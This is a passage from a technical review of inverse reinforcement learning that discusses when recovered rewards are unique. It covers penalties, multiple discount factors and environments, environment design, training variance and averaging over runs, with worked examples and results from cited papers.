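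Unless it is tiny, a penalty also changes the fit. With stop signs as the commuter's only feature, samples with seven, eight or nine ring-road trips out of ten gave weights of −0.42, −0.69 and −1.10. Subtracting 0.1 times the squared weight from the objective changes these to −0.34, −0.54 and −0.77. The range shrinks by more than a third, so different samples of trips give more similar weights. But if the commuter really takes the ring road 80% of the time, the method underestimates the dislike of stop signs no matter how many trips are in the data, and the learned policy takes the ring road only 75% of the time.

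### Rewards that rarely change or use few features

Some selection rules are based on a belief about the reward's structure. Shehab and colleagues studied demonstrators whose reward may change over time. Their first rule is to choose the reward that changes the fewest times.

Their algorithm starts at the last time step and works backwards. It finds the longest final stretch that a single constant reward can explain, fixes that stretch, and starts a new one just before it. They prove that this finds the smallest possible number of reward changes in polynomial time.

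They tested it on a 5-by-5 grid over 50 time steps, with five changes at random times and ten different reward functions. With the exact policy, the algorithm found all the changes. With a policy estimated from 8 million trajectories, it also found all five, but it found an average of only 3.5 from 1 million trajectories and 1.1 from 200,000. The method accepts any reward consistent with the estimated policy to within sampling error, so scarce data bias the result towards rewards that hardly change.

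The rule determines how many times the reward changes, but it may not determine when it changes or what its values are. When several sets of change times have the same number of changes, the algorithm always returns the earliest times. Between changes, it picks any constant reward that fits. The test measured agreement with the true change times, and the spread in its results is across ten different problems, so it doesn't measure how much the reward would vary between runs on one problem.

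Their second rule assumes that the rewards at all time steps are weighted sums of the same few unknown features. If each time step's rewards form one column of a matrix, the number of features needed is the matrix's rank. Minimising rank directly is hard, so they minimise a convex substitute, the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values.

In their experiment, the true reward had two features, a home square and a water square, whose weights drifted over time. They learned rewards from the exact policy on an open grid and used them to compute policies for two altered grids, one with barriers and one with squares that were hard to leave. They scored each policy by the log-likelihood it gave to the true agent's trajectories, where closer to zero is better.

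| Policy | Grid with barriers | Grid with sticky squares |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Low-rank reward | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Earlier method for changing rewards | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL, constant reward | −1.324 | −1.328 |

This test was favourable because the low-rank assumption was true by construction, but it's still good evidence that IRL with a correct structural assumption can recover a reward that transfers.

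The individual features are still not unique. For example, a reward of 2 for home and 1 for water can also be written as 1.5 times "home plus water" plus 0.5 times "home minus water". Shehab and colleagues aligned their recovered features with the true ones before plotting them. This isn't possible without the true features, so in that case it is better to compare whole rewards between runs than individual features.

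### Why neural networks lose the guarantee

The uniqueness argument for the sum-of-squares penalty requires the reward to be linear in its parameters, as in a table with one number per state and action. A neural network's output is not linear in its weights, so the objective may have many separate peaks, and runs with different starting weights can end at different ones.

Sometimes two networks tie for the best possible score. Suppose a network learns a reward for the distance a driver keeps from parked cars, and the data require values of 0, 0, 1 and 3 at distances of 0, 1, 2 and 3 metres. A network with a single unit fits these values perfectly if the unit has a threshold of 1.5 metres and a slope of 2 above it. So does a network with two units that have thresholds of 1 and 2 metres and a slope of 1 each.

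A unit's slope is the product of its incoming and outgoing weights, so the smallest sum of squared weights that can produce a slope of $m$ is $2m$. Both networks therefore have a penalty of 4, the lowest possible, so even a perfect optimiser could return either one. At 1.5 metres, however, the first gives a reward of 0 and the second gives 0.5.

A penalty may still reduce the variation between networks, but the convexity argument no longer guarantees this, so an experimenter has to measure it.

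### BC-IRL

In *BC-IRL*, Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) use neural networks and try to choose rewards that are useful away from the demonstrations. They argue that maximum-entropy methods learn high rewards near the demonstrated states and low ones everywhere else, which gives a new policy little guidance when it starts somewhere unfamiliar.

BC-IRL evaluates a reward by how closely a policy trained on it matches the expert. In each round, it updates the policy slightly using the current reward and measures the squared difference between the policy's actions and the expert's. It then calculates how a small change in the reward would have changed the policy update, and adjusts the reward to reduce the squared difference. The policy explores during training, so the reward has to give useful guidance in states the expert never visited.

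In the first test, a point had to reach the centre of a square, and four demonstrations approached the centre from the corners. BC-IRL learned a bowl-shaped reward around the centre, while adversarial IRL learned an X-shaped reward along the four demonstrated paths. Szot and colleagues then trained new policies from new starting positions, using three seeds. The average squared distance from the goal was 0.04 ± 0.01 for BC-IRL and 0.53 ± 0.78 for adversarial IRL.

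The paper labels these ranges as standard errors, but the standard error of a nonnegative quantity cannot exceed its mean, so 0.78 is probably a standard deviation. If it is the standard deviation across the three seeds, adversarial IRL worked in two runs, which ended within 0.2 of the goal, and failed badly in the third, which ended about 1.4 away.

Part of the difference also comes from how easy the rewards are to learn from. With three times as much training, policies on the adversarial reward reached 0.08 ± 0.01. The X peaks near the right place, but a policy takes longer to find the peak.

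The second test used a simulated Fetch robot arm, 100 demonstrations and three seeds. The robot had to reach goals inside a cube whose sides were 0.2 metres long during reward learning and up to 0.55 metres long during testing.

| Sides of test cube | New policy, BC-IRL reward | New policy, adversarial IRL reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.96 ± 0.04 |
| 0.40 m | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.94 ± 0.03 |
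| 0.55 m | 0.76 ± 0.16 | 0.34 ± 0.01 |

In the largest cube, BC-IRL had a much higher success rate than adversarial IRL, but it also varied much more between seeds, because adversarial IRL failed about equally often with every seed. On a three-fingered robot, with one demonstration and five seeds, BC-IRL's final distance from the goal in the widest test (0.0061 ± 0.001) was about half that of adversarial IRL (0.0117 ± 0.0015).

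These results are good evidence that BC-IRL's rewards generalise better on reaching tasks. Szot and colleagues compared policies trained on the rewards but did not compare the rewards from different seeds, so we don't know how much the rewards vary between runs.

### Causal-invariance regularisation

Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, note that demonstrations often come from several experts with different habits. Suppose 40 of 51 recorded drivers pass a bakery on their way to the office. A method that pools all the trips may treat driving past the bakery as part of the goal.

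Their penalty is computed separately for each group of experts and favours a reward whose weights suit every group at once. For maximum-entropy IRL, the penalty for each group is the squared difference between that group's average features and the policy's. No policy can match both the drivers who pass the bakery and those who don't, so the penalty pushes the network that computes the features towards ignoring the bakery and keeping what all the drivers share.

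Ovinnikov and colleagues first compared rewards by eye on a grid where three groups of experts, one far larger than the others, took different paths to the same corner. Ordinary maximum-entropy IRL overfitted the recorded paths, with or without a sum-of-squares penalty. The causal-invariance penalty produced a reward that accounted for the different paths.

They then learned rewards for five simulated robots from ten demonstrations each, and trained new policies after randomly changing the robots' body masses. The table shows the true returns with adversarial IRL and five seeds. The smoothness penalty limits how sharply the reward can change between similar inputs.

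| Robot | No penalty | Smoothness penalty | Causal-invariance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 581 ± 1,049 | 1,194 ± 1,583 | 1,880 ± 935 |
| Walker2d | −3 ± 1 | 3,388 ± 1,586 | 4,163 ± 517 |
| Hopper | 78 ± 88 | 3,383 ± 234 | 3,335 ± 222 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,046 ± 461 | 4,389 ± 727 | 4,478 ± 533 |
| Humanoid | 4,452 ± 1,759 | 1,789 ± 1,643 | 5,108 ± 119 |

The smallest spread in the table is for Walker2d without a penalty, where every run failed. The experiment also covered two other adversarial methods, giving 15 comparisons in all between the causal-invariance penalty and no penalty. The penalty raised the average return in all 15 but also increased the spread in 12, mostly because the unpenalised runs failed so consistently. In the table, the causal-invariance penalty gave a smaller spread than the smoothness penalty on all five robots.

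The argument for the penalty relies on the likelihood being convex in the reward weights. This holds for fixed features, but here a neural network learns the features, so the penalty doesn't guarantee a unique reward.

The best penalty strength also varied between robots, and Ovinnikov and colleagues chose it separately for each one from values between 0.1 and 100. They say the method's main limitation is that it has no automatic way to choose this strength. They could compare strengths using the true returns. Someone who needs IRL because the true reward is unknown cannot make that comparison, and would probably see smaller gains.

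## Adding observations that tell rewards apart

A selection rule can make every run return the same reward, but it can't establish whether that reward is the true one. That requires new evidence other than more recordings of the same commute.

Extra trips reduce sampling error, but they only make the estimate of the 80% more precise. Infinitely many pairs of weights for stop signs and minutes still produce that figure.

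A few trips in the new town would help much more, because one recovered reward predicts that the commuter takes the long route there 95% of the time and the other predicts 13%. If the true figure is 13%, the two towns give two equations for the two weights, and the only solution is about −1.34 per stop sign and −0.32 per minute.

### A second discount factor in the two-state world

The myopic and destination rewards both make the agent leave A 80% of the time at a discount factor of 0.5. Suppose we also observe the same agent at a discount factor of 0, where only the immediate reward counts. It leaves A 80% of the time under the myopic reward and about 60% of the time under the destination reward, the same figures as for the jammed door.

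Let $d$ be how much more B is worth than A, which is 0 under the myopic reward and 2 under the destination reward. For any reward that fits the 80% policy, the log-odds of leaving A at a discount factor of $\gamma$ are $1.39+(\gamma-0.5)\,d$. The second term is zero at the original discount factor of 0.5, so the original policy gives no information about $d$, but the policy at any other discount factor determines it.

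A small change in the discount factor is much less useful than a large one. If the measured log-odds are off by 0.1 in both states, the inferred gap is off by 0.2 when the second discount factor is 0, but by 1 when it is 0.4.

A deadline can have a similar effect within one environment. Nothing follows the last step, so the agent acts then as if its discount factor were 0. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour before a deadline can identify the reward up to a constant if the reward is the same at every step and the analyst knows the final payoff. The agent must also be able to reach every state in the same number of steps, and different action sequences must lead it to spend sufficiently different amounts of time in each state.

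### The identification theorem

The general result concerns two agents who share a reward but have different discount factors or transitions. Each agent's policy gives its own feasible set, and the true reward is in both. A reward is in both sets if there are value functions $v_1$ and $v_2$ such that, for every state and action,

$$\lambda\log\pi_1(a|s)-\gamma_1\mathbb{E}_1[v_1(s')]+v_1(s)=\lambda\log\pi_2(a|s)-\gamma_2\mathbb{E}_2[v_2(s')]+v_2(s)$$

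With $n$ states and $k$ actions, this gives $nk$ equations for $2n$ unknown values. Cao and colleagues prove that the two policies determine the reward up to a constant if the settings are *value-distinguishing*. This means that

$$w_1(s)-\gamma_1\mathbb{E}_1[w_1(s')]=w_2(s)-\gamma_2\mathbb{E}_2[w_2(s')]$$

holds for every state and action only if $w_1$ or $w_2$ is constant. Each side is a change to the reward that preserves one agent's policy. The condition therefore rules out any change, other than a constant, that preserves both policies at once.

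The analyst has to know both policies, both sets of transitions, both discount factors and $\lambda$. If the equations have no solution, no single reward explains both agents.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this condition into one that a computer can check directly:

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1P^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2P^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1P^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2P^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix}=2n-1$$

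Here $P^1_a$ and $P^2_a$ are the transition matrices for action $a$ in the two settings. The matrix doesn't involve the policies, so an experimenter can check whether two settings are different enough before recording anyone. If the transitions are estimated, tiny errors can change the rank, so Rolland and colleagues also give a minimum margin that the estimated matrix has to meet.

If the agents differ only in their discount factors, the condition is the same as for identifying a state-only reward from a single agent. The traveller who alternates between towns and trains therefore fails it, whichever discount factors we observe.

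Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and all of them met the condition. A 10-by-10 grid in which one agent's moves went astray more often than the other's also met it, and the reward recovered there matched the true one up to a constant. Each of the 100 seeds produced a different environment, so these experiments tested identifiability and accuracy rather than agreement between repeated runs. If the solver is exact, repeated runs will agree up to a constant, because the equations have only one solution up to a constant.

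### The same six starting points with two policies

Cao and colleagues tested repeated runs by giving their learner a second exact policy and starting it from the same six initialisations. The two policies had discount factors of 0.95 and 0.25. To match both, the learner adjusted 70 numbers, which made up one reward and two value functions.

The loss again fell quickly to nearly zero, but the errors in the recovered rewards were an order of magnitude smaller than with one policy. The six rewards still differed slightly, which Cao and colleagues attribute to the optimiser.

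The learned policies fit slightly worse than before, with errors of about one part in a thousand, compared with one in ten thousand when the learner had only one policy to match. An experimenter who judged the two experiments by their fit would have preferred the one that recovered the wrong rewards.

This is direct evidence that a second discount factor can improve both agreement and accuracy. However, it comes from a single small environment, and few analysts will have exact policies for two known discount factors.

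### Rewards that no number of experts can identify

Rolland and colleagues prove that some ambiguity remains, however many agents we observe, when the environment has an *exogenous* variable, which changes over time regardless of what the agent does. For a driver, the weather is such a variable. Adding 5 to the reward of every action on rainy days changes none of the driver's decisions, because the driver can't influence the rain.

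This kind of ambiguity is often harmless. If the driver moves to a town with a different climate, the extra 5 still changes nothing. Rolland and colleagues give a second rank test, which checks whether every reward that fits the observed agents also produces an optimal policy in a new environment. The new environment passes if observing an agent there would not narrow the feasible set further.

They applied the test to a grid where wind pushes the agent one square in a random direction. After four agents, each with a different pattern of winds, observing more agents added no information. The reward was still not identifiable, but a policy trained on the recovered reward was optimal under new winds. Two runs could therefore return different rewards and still lead to the same behaviour.

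Assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features can remove the remaining ambiguity. In a model of a firm that invests while its productivity fluctuates, observing two firms with different volatility gave a matrix of rank 552, far short of the required 799. When Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment, observing the same two firms was enough to identify all three weights exactly.

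### When the discount factors are unknown

An analyst rarely knows how far ahead a person looks. Suppose the destination agent's second discount factor is really 0.2, so the agent leaves A 69% of the time. An analyst who thinks the factor is 0 will infer a value gap of 1.2 instead of 2. The resulting reward is wrong but fits both policies exactly, so every run can return it.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) found this problem in a small test environment with two experts. They tried pairs of assumed discount factors at intervals of 0.01. For every pair, exactly one reward, up to a constant, fitted both experts. About 40% of these rewards did poorly on new tasks.

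With a third expert, no reward fitted unless the discount factors were correct. This also held in two other environments. Each extra expert adds more equations than unknowns, so wrong discount factors are more likely to produce a contradiction.

Three experts are not always enough to tell rewards apart, though. In the two-state world, agents with discount factors of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 and a value gap of 2 behave exactly like agents with discount factors of 0.5, 0.26 and 0.1 and a gap of 2.5.

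Yao and colleagues also developed two algorithms that search for the discount factors and the reward together. The learned discount factors were in the right order but did not match the true values exactly. They mainly tested how well the learned rewards worked on new tasks, which measures accuracy rather than agreement between runs.

### Choosing the next environment

Amin and Singh let the learner choose the environments, whereas the methods discussed so far use whatever environments are available. They assume that the agent always acts optimally and that its reward depends only on the state. They call ambiguity in the reward's units *representational*, because no experiment can remove it, and the remaining ambiguity *experimental*, because observing the agent in more environments can remove it.

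Suppose first that the experimenter can build any transitions. To find the state with the highest reward, the experimenter pairs up the states and lets the agent choose whether to stay in its current state or move to the other state in the pair. Each experiment halves the number of candidates. The same procedure finds the state with the lowest reward.

In every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there for good and taking a gamble that moves it for good to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best state otherwise. The value of $\alpha$ at which the agent's choice switches shows where the state's reward lies between the two extremes. The experimenter can search for this value in all the states at once, halving the range of possible values with each experiment. With 100 states and a precision of 1% of the full range, the whole process takes about 20 experiments.

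Real experimenters have far less control over the environment, so in their maze tests Amin and Singh let the learner only place walls. Their greedy method keeps the set of all rewards that fit the behaviour so far. It then looks for the maze that guarantees the largest reduction in the volume of this set, whatever the agent does. In the tests, it compared ten randomly generated mazes each round.

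After 25 mazes, the greedy method's largest error in any square averaged 0.27, on a scale where the best square was worth 10. The better of two methods that chose mazes at random averaged 0.97, which the greedy method had reached after 16 mazes. The random methods seemed to stop improving, perhaps because their new mazes were too similar to earlier ones to add anything.

Each of the 20 simulations used a newly drawn reward, so the test measured accuracy rather than variation between runs. However, if repeated runs on the same reward had an average error of 0.27, their results would differ by at most 0.54 on average.

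Reducing the volume of the feasible set can waste demonstrations on differences that never affect a decision. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead choose the environment where the learner's current uncertainty would be most costly:

$$\max_T\,\min_\pi\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_{R,T}-V^\pi_{R,T}\right]$$

$T$ is a candidate environment, and the expectation is over the learner's current probability distribution over rewards. $V^*_{R,T}$ is the best achievable value under reward $R$, and $V^\pi_{R,T}$ is the value of policy $\pi$. For each environment, the method finds the policy with the smallest expected loss. It then selects the environment where this smallest loss is largest and requests a demonstration there.

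For example, suppose the two rewards recovered for the commuter are equally likely. In the old town, the ring road is best under both rewards, so taking it has an expected loss of zero, which another demonstration there cannot reduce. In the new town, always taking the long route has an expected loss of 0.93 and always taking the short one has an expected loss of 1.47. Even the better option there has a loss above zero, so the method would choose the new town for the next demonstration.

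The experimenter needs a set of environments to choose from, or simulators of them, and an expert willing to demonstrate in each chosen one. In one illustration, an expert walks to the nearest of three goals while avoiding lava. Recordings from a fixed maze would only ever show one goal. With three mazes chosen in turn, the method located all three goals and most of the lava.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also tested learned rewards under unfamiliar transitions, in mazes and on simulated robots. They report that choosing the environments made the rewards more robust and reduced the number of demonstrations needed. Such tests measure how useful a reward is, and their results could improve without repeated runs recovering more similar rewards.

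### Asking about neglected features

A demonstrator may also leave part of the reward ambiguous through inattention. Someone teaching a robot to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and pass a laptop at varying distances. The recordings don't show whether the person doesn't care about the distance or wasn't thinking about it.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) models this by giving each feature a reward weight $\theta_i$ and an attention level $\beta_i$. Only the product $\beta_i\theta_i$ affects the demonstrations, so a product near zero can come from a weight near zero or from low attention. Asking the person to attend to the feature raises $\beta_i$ without changing $\theta_i$, which separates the two causes much as a new discount factor separates immediate from future reward.

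The method measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations and compares this with the variation produced by simulated demonstrators who either attend to the feature or ignore it. If the comparison suggests that the person ignored a feature, the robot names it and asks for more demonstrations that take it into account. For each set of demonstrations, the method then gives more weight to the features the person was probably attending to.

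In simulations with a robot arm, the demonstrator ignored one or two of four features in ten initial demonstrations and then gave up to five more. Over five seeds, targeted requests generally led to a better reward than requests about random features. The advantage varied between features. When the demonstrator ignored the cup's height above the table, the initial reward already did well because attending to the other three features also happened to produce good heights.

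The study with real people is less conclusive. Twelve participants guided a physical robot arm under three conditions: the robot gave no guidance, showed its current behaviour, or named the neglected feature. The learned reward's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature and fell by 0.018 and 0.016 in the other two conditions.

The improvement depended on the weighting. When Merker and colleagues weighted all the demonstrations equally, the score fell by 0.017 even after the robot had named the feature. When they used the special weighting in every condition, the differences between conditions were not statistically significant. The robot always named the right feature, which it might not do in practice.

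Merker and colleagues repeated the reward learning 100 times to allow for its randomness and used the median score. This makes the reported accuracy steadier, but it doesn't show how similar the 100 rewards were.

### Whether demonstrators share one reward

All of these methods need some part of the reward to stay the same while something else changes, and this may not hold for real demonstrators. Two doctors who differ in how far they look ahead may also differ in what they want for a patient, and a driver may care more about scratching a hired car than an old one.

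An analyst who assumes that two agents share a reward can fail to notice that they don't. Suppose the first agent has the myopic reward and a discount factor of 0.5, and leaves A 80% of the time. The second has the destination reward and a discount factor of 0, and leaves A 60% of the time. The analyst will infer the destination reward for both. That reward satisfies the equations and all the runs can agree on it, even though it is wrong for the first agent.

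In other cases the problem would be visible in the data. If the second agent left A 60% of the time but stayed in B 80% of the time, no single reward would fit both agents. An analyst should therefore check how well the best shared reward fits before trusting it, but a good fit is weak evidence that the demonstrators share it.

Rolland and colleagues answer that the demonstrations could come from one person whose environment changes over time, as a financial market does. This is reasonable when transitions change over a short period, but less helpful when the discount factor changes, because that probably requires different people. Yao and colleagues describe the shared reward as a first step and leave to future work the case where rewards and planning horizons both vary.

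Amin, Jiang and Singh, in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, relax the assumption by letting part of the reward change from task to task, as long as the learner knows that part. The known part might be a reward for parking successfully. The rest represents a person's general preferences, such as courtesy to other drivers, and stays the same across tasks.

If the learner can choose the tasks, it needs few demonstrations. In one example, a reference state has a reward of zero, and in every other state the person can either stay or move to the reference state for good. The learner adds a known task reward to each state and observes whether the person stays, which shows whether the total is above or below zero. It then adjusts the task rewards and repeats. If the hidden rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations determine all of them to within 0.01, however many states there are.

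If the learner can't choose the tasks, there is no general guarantee that it will identify the reward, because the same task might come up every day and reveal nothing new. Amin and colleagues instead limit how often the learner makes a serious mistake, with the person giving a demonstration after each one. For a reward with 10 features and a tolerance of 0.1, the learner makes at most about 1,060 such mistakes. They prove these results but report no experiments, and the proofs still require the person's general preferences to stay fixed.

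## Stabilising training and averaging over runs

Even when only one reward fits the evidence, or a selection rule picks one, noisy training can make runs return different rewards. An experimenter can make each run less noisy, or average the results of several runs.

### Noise within a run and spread across runs

An IRL run adjusts its reward many times, each time following an estimate of the gradient, the slope of the objective. If the program estimates the policy's average from a few simulated trips, the gradient estimate varies from round to round. Reducing this variance within a run doesn't always reduce the variance across runs, which is how much their final rewards differ.

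In the commuter example, if stop signs are the only feature, simulating more trips per round makes different runs end much closer together. With 10 new trips per round and a step size of 0.1, the weight keeps fluctuating once it is near −0.69, with a standard deviation of about 0.07. With 1,000 trips per round, the standard deviation is about 0.007.

If the reward also includes minutes, better sampling solves only part of the problem. A trip's minutes always equal 14 minus twice its stop signs, so every gradient estimate, however noisy, changes the weight on minutes by −2 for each +1 on stop signs. Each run's weights therefore move along a line with a fixed slope. Noise spreads the runs along this line, while different starting values put them on different parallel lines. Even with 1,000 trips per round, a run that starts with both weights at 0 ends near −0.14 on stop signs and +0.28 on minutes,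 and one that starts with both at −1 ends near −1.34 and −0.32.

More accurate gradients also can't correct for an unusual sample of demonstrations. If the ten recorded trips happen to include seven on the ring road, runs with exact gradients and stop signs as the only feature all end at −0.42. Reducing gradient noise therefore makes runs agree more closely if they use the same demonstrations and the objective has a single best reward. With a neural network, the objective may have several peaks, and noise can affect which one a run reaches, so the effect of reducing it is harder to predict.

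### Better samples in X-MEN

In *X-MEN*, Ding and Xue (2022) study a problem where even estimating the gradient is hard. They assume the analyst already knows some constraints on whole routes, such as a rule that at least half of a route's squares must lie in a certain area. The gradient depends on the average features of the routes that the current reward makes likely, but there are usually too many permitted routes to list.

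X-MEN estimates this average by importance sampling. It draws samples from a convenient distribution that ignores the transition probabilities, then weights the samples to account for those probabilities, so that they represent the intended distribution.

A solver can find a permitted route, but it might return the same one every time. To draw routes fairly, X-MEN adds random constraints, each of which removes about half of the remaining routes, until only one is left. Averages over routes drawn this way are correct to within a chosen factor $\delta$.

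For rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features, Ding and Xue give this bound:

$$\mathbb{E}[L(\bar\theta)]-L^*\le\frac{\delta^2}{2\eta K}\lVert\theta_0-\theta^*\rVert^2+\frac{\eta}{\delta^2}\left(\frac{\sigma_1^2}{M_1}+\frac{\sigma_2^2}{M_2}\right)$$

$L$ is the loss, which is lower when the demonstrations are more probable, and $L^*$ is its minimum, reached at the best weights $\theta^*$. The run takes $K$ steps of size $\eta$ from the starting weights $\theta_0$ and returns the average of its weights, $\bar\theta$. Each step uses $M_1$ demonstrations and two sets of $M_2$ sampled routes. The feature variances are at most $\sigma_1^2$ for the demonstrations and $\sigma_2^2$ for the routes. More steps shrink the first term. The second term comes from gradient noise, and doubling both sample sizes halves it.

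Ding and Xue treat their gradient estimate as unbiased when sampling is perfect. But the estimate is a ratio of two sample averages, which is generally slightly biased if transitions are uncertain, so the bound is probably only approximate in that case.

The bound also limits the loss, not the distance between recovered rewards. When stop signs are the commuter's only feature, a loss within 0.001 of the minimum puts the weight within about 0.06 of its best value. But when minutes are also a feature, the two very different pairs of weights both have exactly the minimum loss.

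On a 9-by-9 grid, all of X-MEN's routes obeyed the constraints, compared with at most half of the routes from each of three competing methods. Two of those methods could not use the constraints, so this result is not surprising. Ding and Xue compared routes and didn't measure how much the recovered reward varied between runs.

### Starting the inner loop in the expert's states

An inner loop can fail because the learner never finds the reward. Suppose a route passes through ten junctions with two roads to choose from at each, leading to 1,024 destinations, and only the expert's destination has a reward. A learner with time to try 500 different destinations will find the right one in about half of the runs. In the other half, it returns a useless policy, and the next reward update relies on that policy.

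*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) makes this search easier by starting the learner in states from the expert's recordings. One of its algorithms works backwards, so in the example it would start at the expert's last junction, where the learner has only two roads to compare, and then move to the junction before it. A second algorithm picks a random moment in a recording, tries a random action there and follows the current policy to the end.

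In the worst case, the number of interactions ordinary IRL needs grows exponentially with the length of the task. Swamy and colleagues prove that each round of their algorithms needs only polynomially many interactions.

But a learner that practises only in the expert's states may not learn to recover from a mistake. In the worst case, its loss grows with the square of the task length, rather than linearly as in ordinary IRL. The practical version, FILTER, can mix expert starts with ordinary ones. It needs a simulator that can start in any state, which a physical robot usually can't.

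Swamy and colleagues also compare two ways to estimate how much better the expert scores than the policy, which is the signal for updating the reward. One compares the rewards at each step of full trajectories from the expert and the policy. The other starts from each of the expert's states and compares the total reward over all the remaining steps, once after the expert's action and once after the policy's. Both estimates have the same average, but if a task has $T$ steps whose rewards vary independently with variance $\sigma^2$, their variances are

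$$2T\sigma^2\quad\text{for full trajectories and}\quad T(T-1)\sigma^2\quad\text{for remaining steps.}$$

For a 100-step task, that is $200\sigma^2$ compared with $9{,}900\sigma^2$. The method therefore trains the reward on full trajectories, although this requires some extra simulation.

In tests on three simulated robots and two large mazes, with ten runs each, FILTER found good policies faster than the same method without expert starts on four of the five tasks. This is good evidence that expert starts make the inner loop easier. The recovered reward may still vary, because the method searches for a reward that separates the expert from the current policy. Once the two behave identically, no reward separates them, so the final reward can be almost arbitrary unless a penalty selects one.

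### Training without an adversary

In adversarial IRL, the recovered reward can depend on when training stops. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, avoid the contest between reward and policy by learning only the action values $Q$. For an entropy-regularised agent with $\lambda=1$, these determine both the policy and the reward:

$$\pi(a|s)=e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)},\qquad r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

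Here $V(s)$ is the logarithm of the sum of $e^{Q(s,a)}$ over the actions.

Garg and colleagues prove that their objective has a single maximum if it includes a suitable penalty on the reward. The penalty is a selection rule, so exact runs will agree, but their agreement is not evidence that the recovered reward is right. In the two-state world, suppose the recordings cover A and B in their long-run proportions and the penalty on squared rewards is very weak. The objective then selects −1.33, −0.22, 0.33 and −0.78, each 0.50 lower than under the ordinary sum-of-squares penalty.

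The guarantee is weaker in practice because, like the one for the sum-of-squares penalty, it doesn't carry over to the weights of a neural network. The penalty also averages over the demonstrator's moves, so it doesn't determine the rewards for moves missing from the recordings. One version of IQ-Learn, which limits how sharply the reward can change, was harder to stabilise on complex tasks even though it has no adversary.

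With a single demonstration for Humanoid, a simulated walking figure, IQ-Learn's policies earned an average return of 5,227, close to the expert's 5,313. GAIL, an adversarial imitation method, scored 233. On Hopper, the rewards IQ-Learn recovered had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones. If two runs both reached 0.99, their rewards would correlate with each other at 0.96 or more. But Garg and colleagues report only one correlation with the true rewards, for one robot, so we can't tell whether every run would do as well.

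They also acknowledge that the recovered rewards depend on the environment's transitions, which makes them hard to reuse elsewhere. Swamy and colleagues similarly warn that methods based on action values may not give consistent rewards when the demonstrations come from environments with different transitions. Such methods may therefore be hard to combine with observations from several environments, one of the best ways to identify the true reward.

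*Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that doesn't learn an explicit reward. The method estimates *successor features*, the discounted feature totals the agent can expect from a given state onwards, and adjusts the policy directly to reduce the difference between the agent's totals and the expert's.

They tested the method on ten simulated control tasks with ten seeds, using one demonstration that recorded states but not actions. Its average normalised return was 16% higher than its competitors'. Switching to a weaker reinforcement learning algorithm barely changed its results but made the adversarial methods worse, so its policies seem to depend less than theirs on the quality of the inner loop.

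The method uses the gap in feature totals as temporary reward weights, but these weights are not useful as a final result. When the commuter's policy takes each route half the time, the gap is −0.6 stop signs and +1.2 minutes. When it takes the ring road 70% of the time, the gap is −0.2 stop signs and +0.4 minutes. At 80% the gap is zero, and at 81% both signs reverse. A successful run therefore ends with weights near zero, whose signs depend on sampling noise. This is fine for someone who wants only a policy, but an auditor or psychologist could not interpret the weights.

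Choosing when to stop training can also improve agreement between runs. Kim and colleagues did this for the router, the network that estimates how far ahead each participant looks. They kept only the training lengths at which the router predicted held-out actions better than an equal mixture of policies, then chose the one with the best agreement across three seeds. This was 500 steps for the street task and 600 for the highway task. A router with too little training can agree across seeds simply because it has learned little, though the prediction test reduces this risk somewhat.

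### Averaging rewards that fit exactly

Averaging rewards from different runs might seem likely to produce a reward that explains nothing, but the theorem of Cao and colleagues shows that this can't happen if every run fits the same policy exactly. Suppose two runs return $f_1$ and $f_2$, with value functions $v_1$ and $v_2$. Adding their formulas and dividing by two gives

$$\frac{f_1+f_2}{2}=\lambda\log\pi(a|s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\bar v(s')]+\bar v(s),\qquad \bar v=\frac{v_1+v_2}{2}$$

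This is the same formula with $\bar v$ in place of $v$. The theorem holds for any value function, so the average reward also produces the policy $\pi$. The argument works for any number of runs and for weighted averages whose weights sum to 1.

For example, the average of the myopic and destination rewards is −1.61, −0.72, 0.28 and −0.61. This averaged reward produces the 80% policy in the original two-state world. When the door out of A jams, it predicts that the agent tries the door 71% of the time, between the two rewards' predictions of 80% and 60%.

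Averaging also works for a demonstrator who always acts optimally. Ng and Russell's condition for a feasible reward is a set of linear inequalities, and if two rewards satisfy them, so does their average.

### What the average converges to

Let $\mu$ be the average reward that a method would return over infinitely many runs, and let $\sigma^2$ be its across-run variance. If $K$ runs are independent, their average $\bar r$ has variance $\sigma^2/K$. Its expected squared distance from the true reward $r^*$ is

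$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\bar r-r^*\rVert^2=\lVert\mu-r^*\rVert^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{K}$$

Averaging shrinks only the second term, so the result approaches $\mu$, which may be far from the true reward. The table shows this for gradient descent in the two-state world, starting from random values with mean 0 and variance 1. The errors again exclude the harmless constant.

| Runs averaged | Across-run variance | Error if truth is myopic | Error if truth is destination | Error if truth is state-only |
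|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.38 | 3.61 | 7.15 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 2.81 | 6.35 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.43 | 2.66 | 6.20 |
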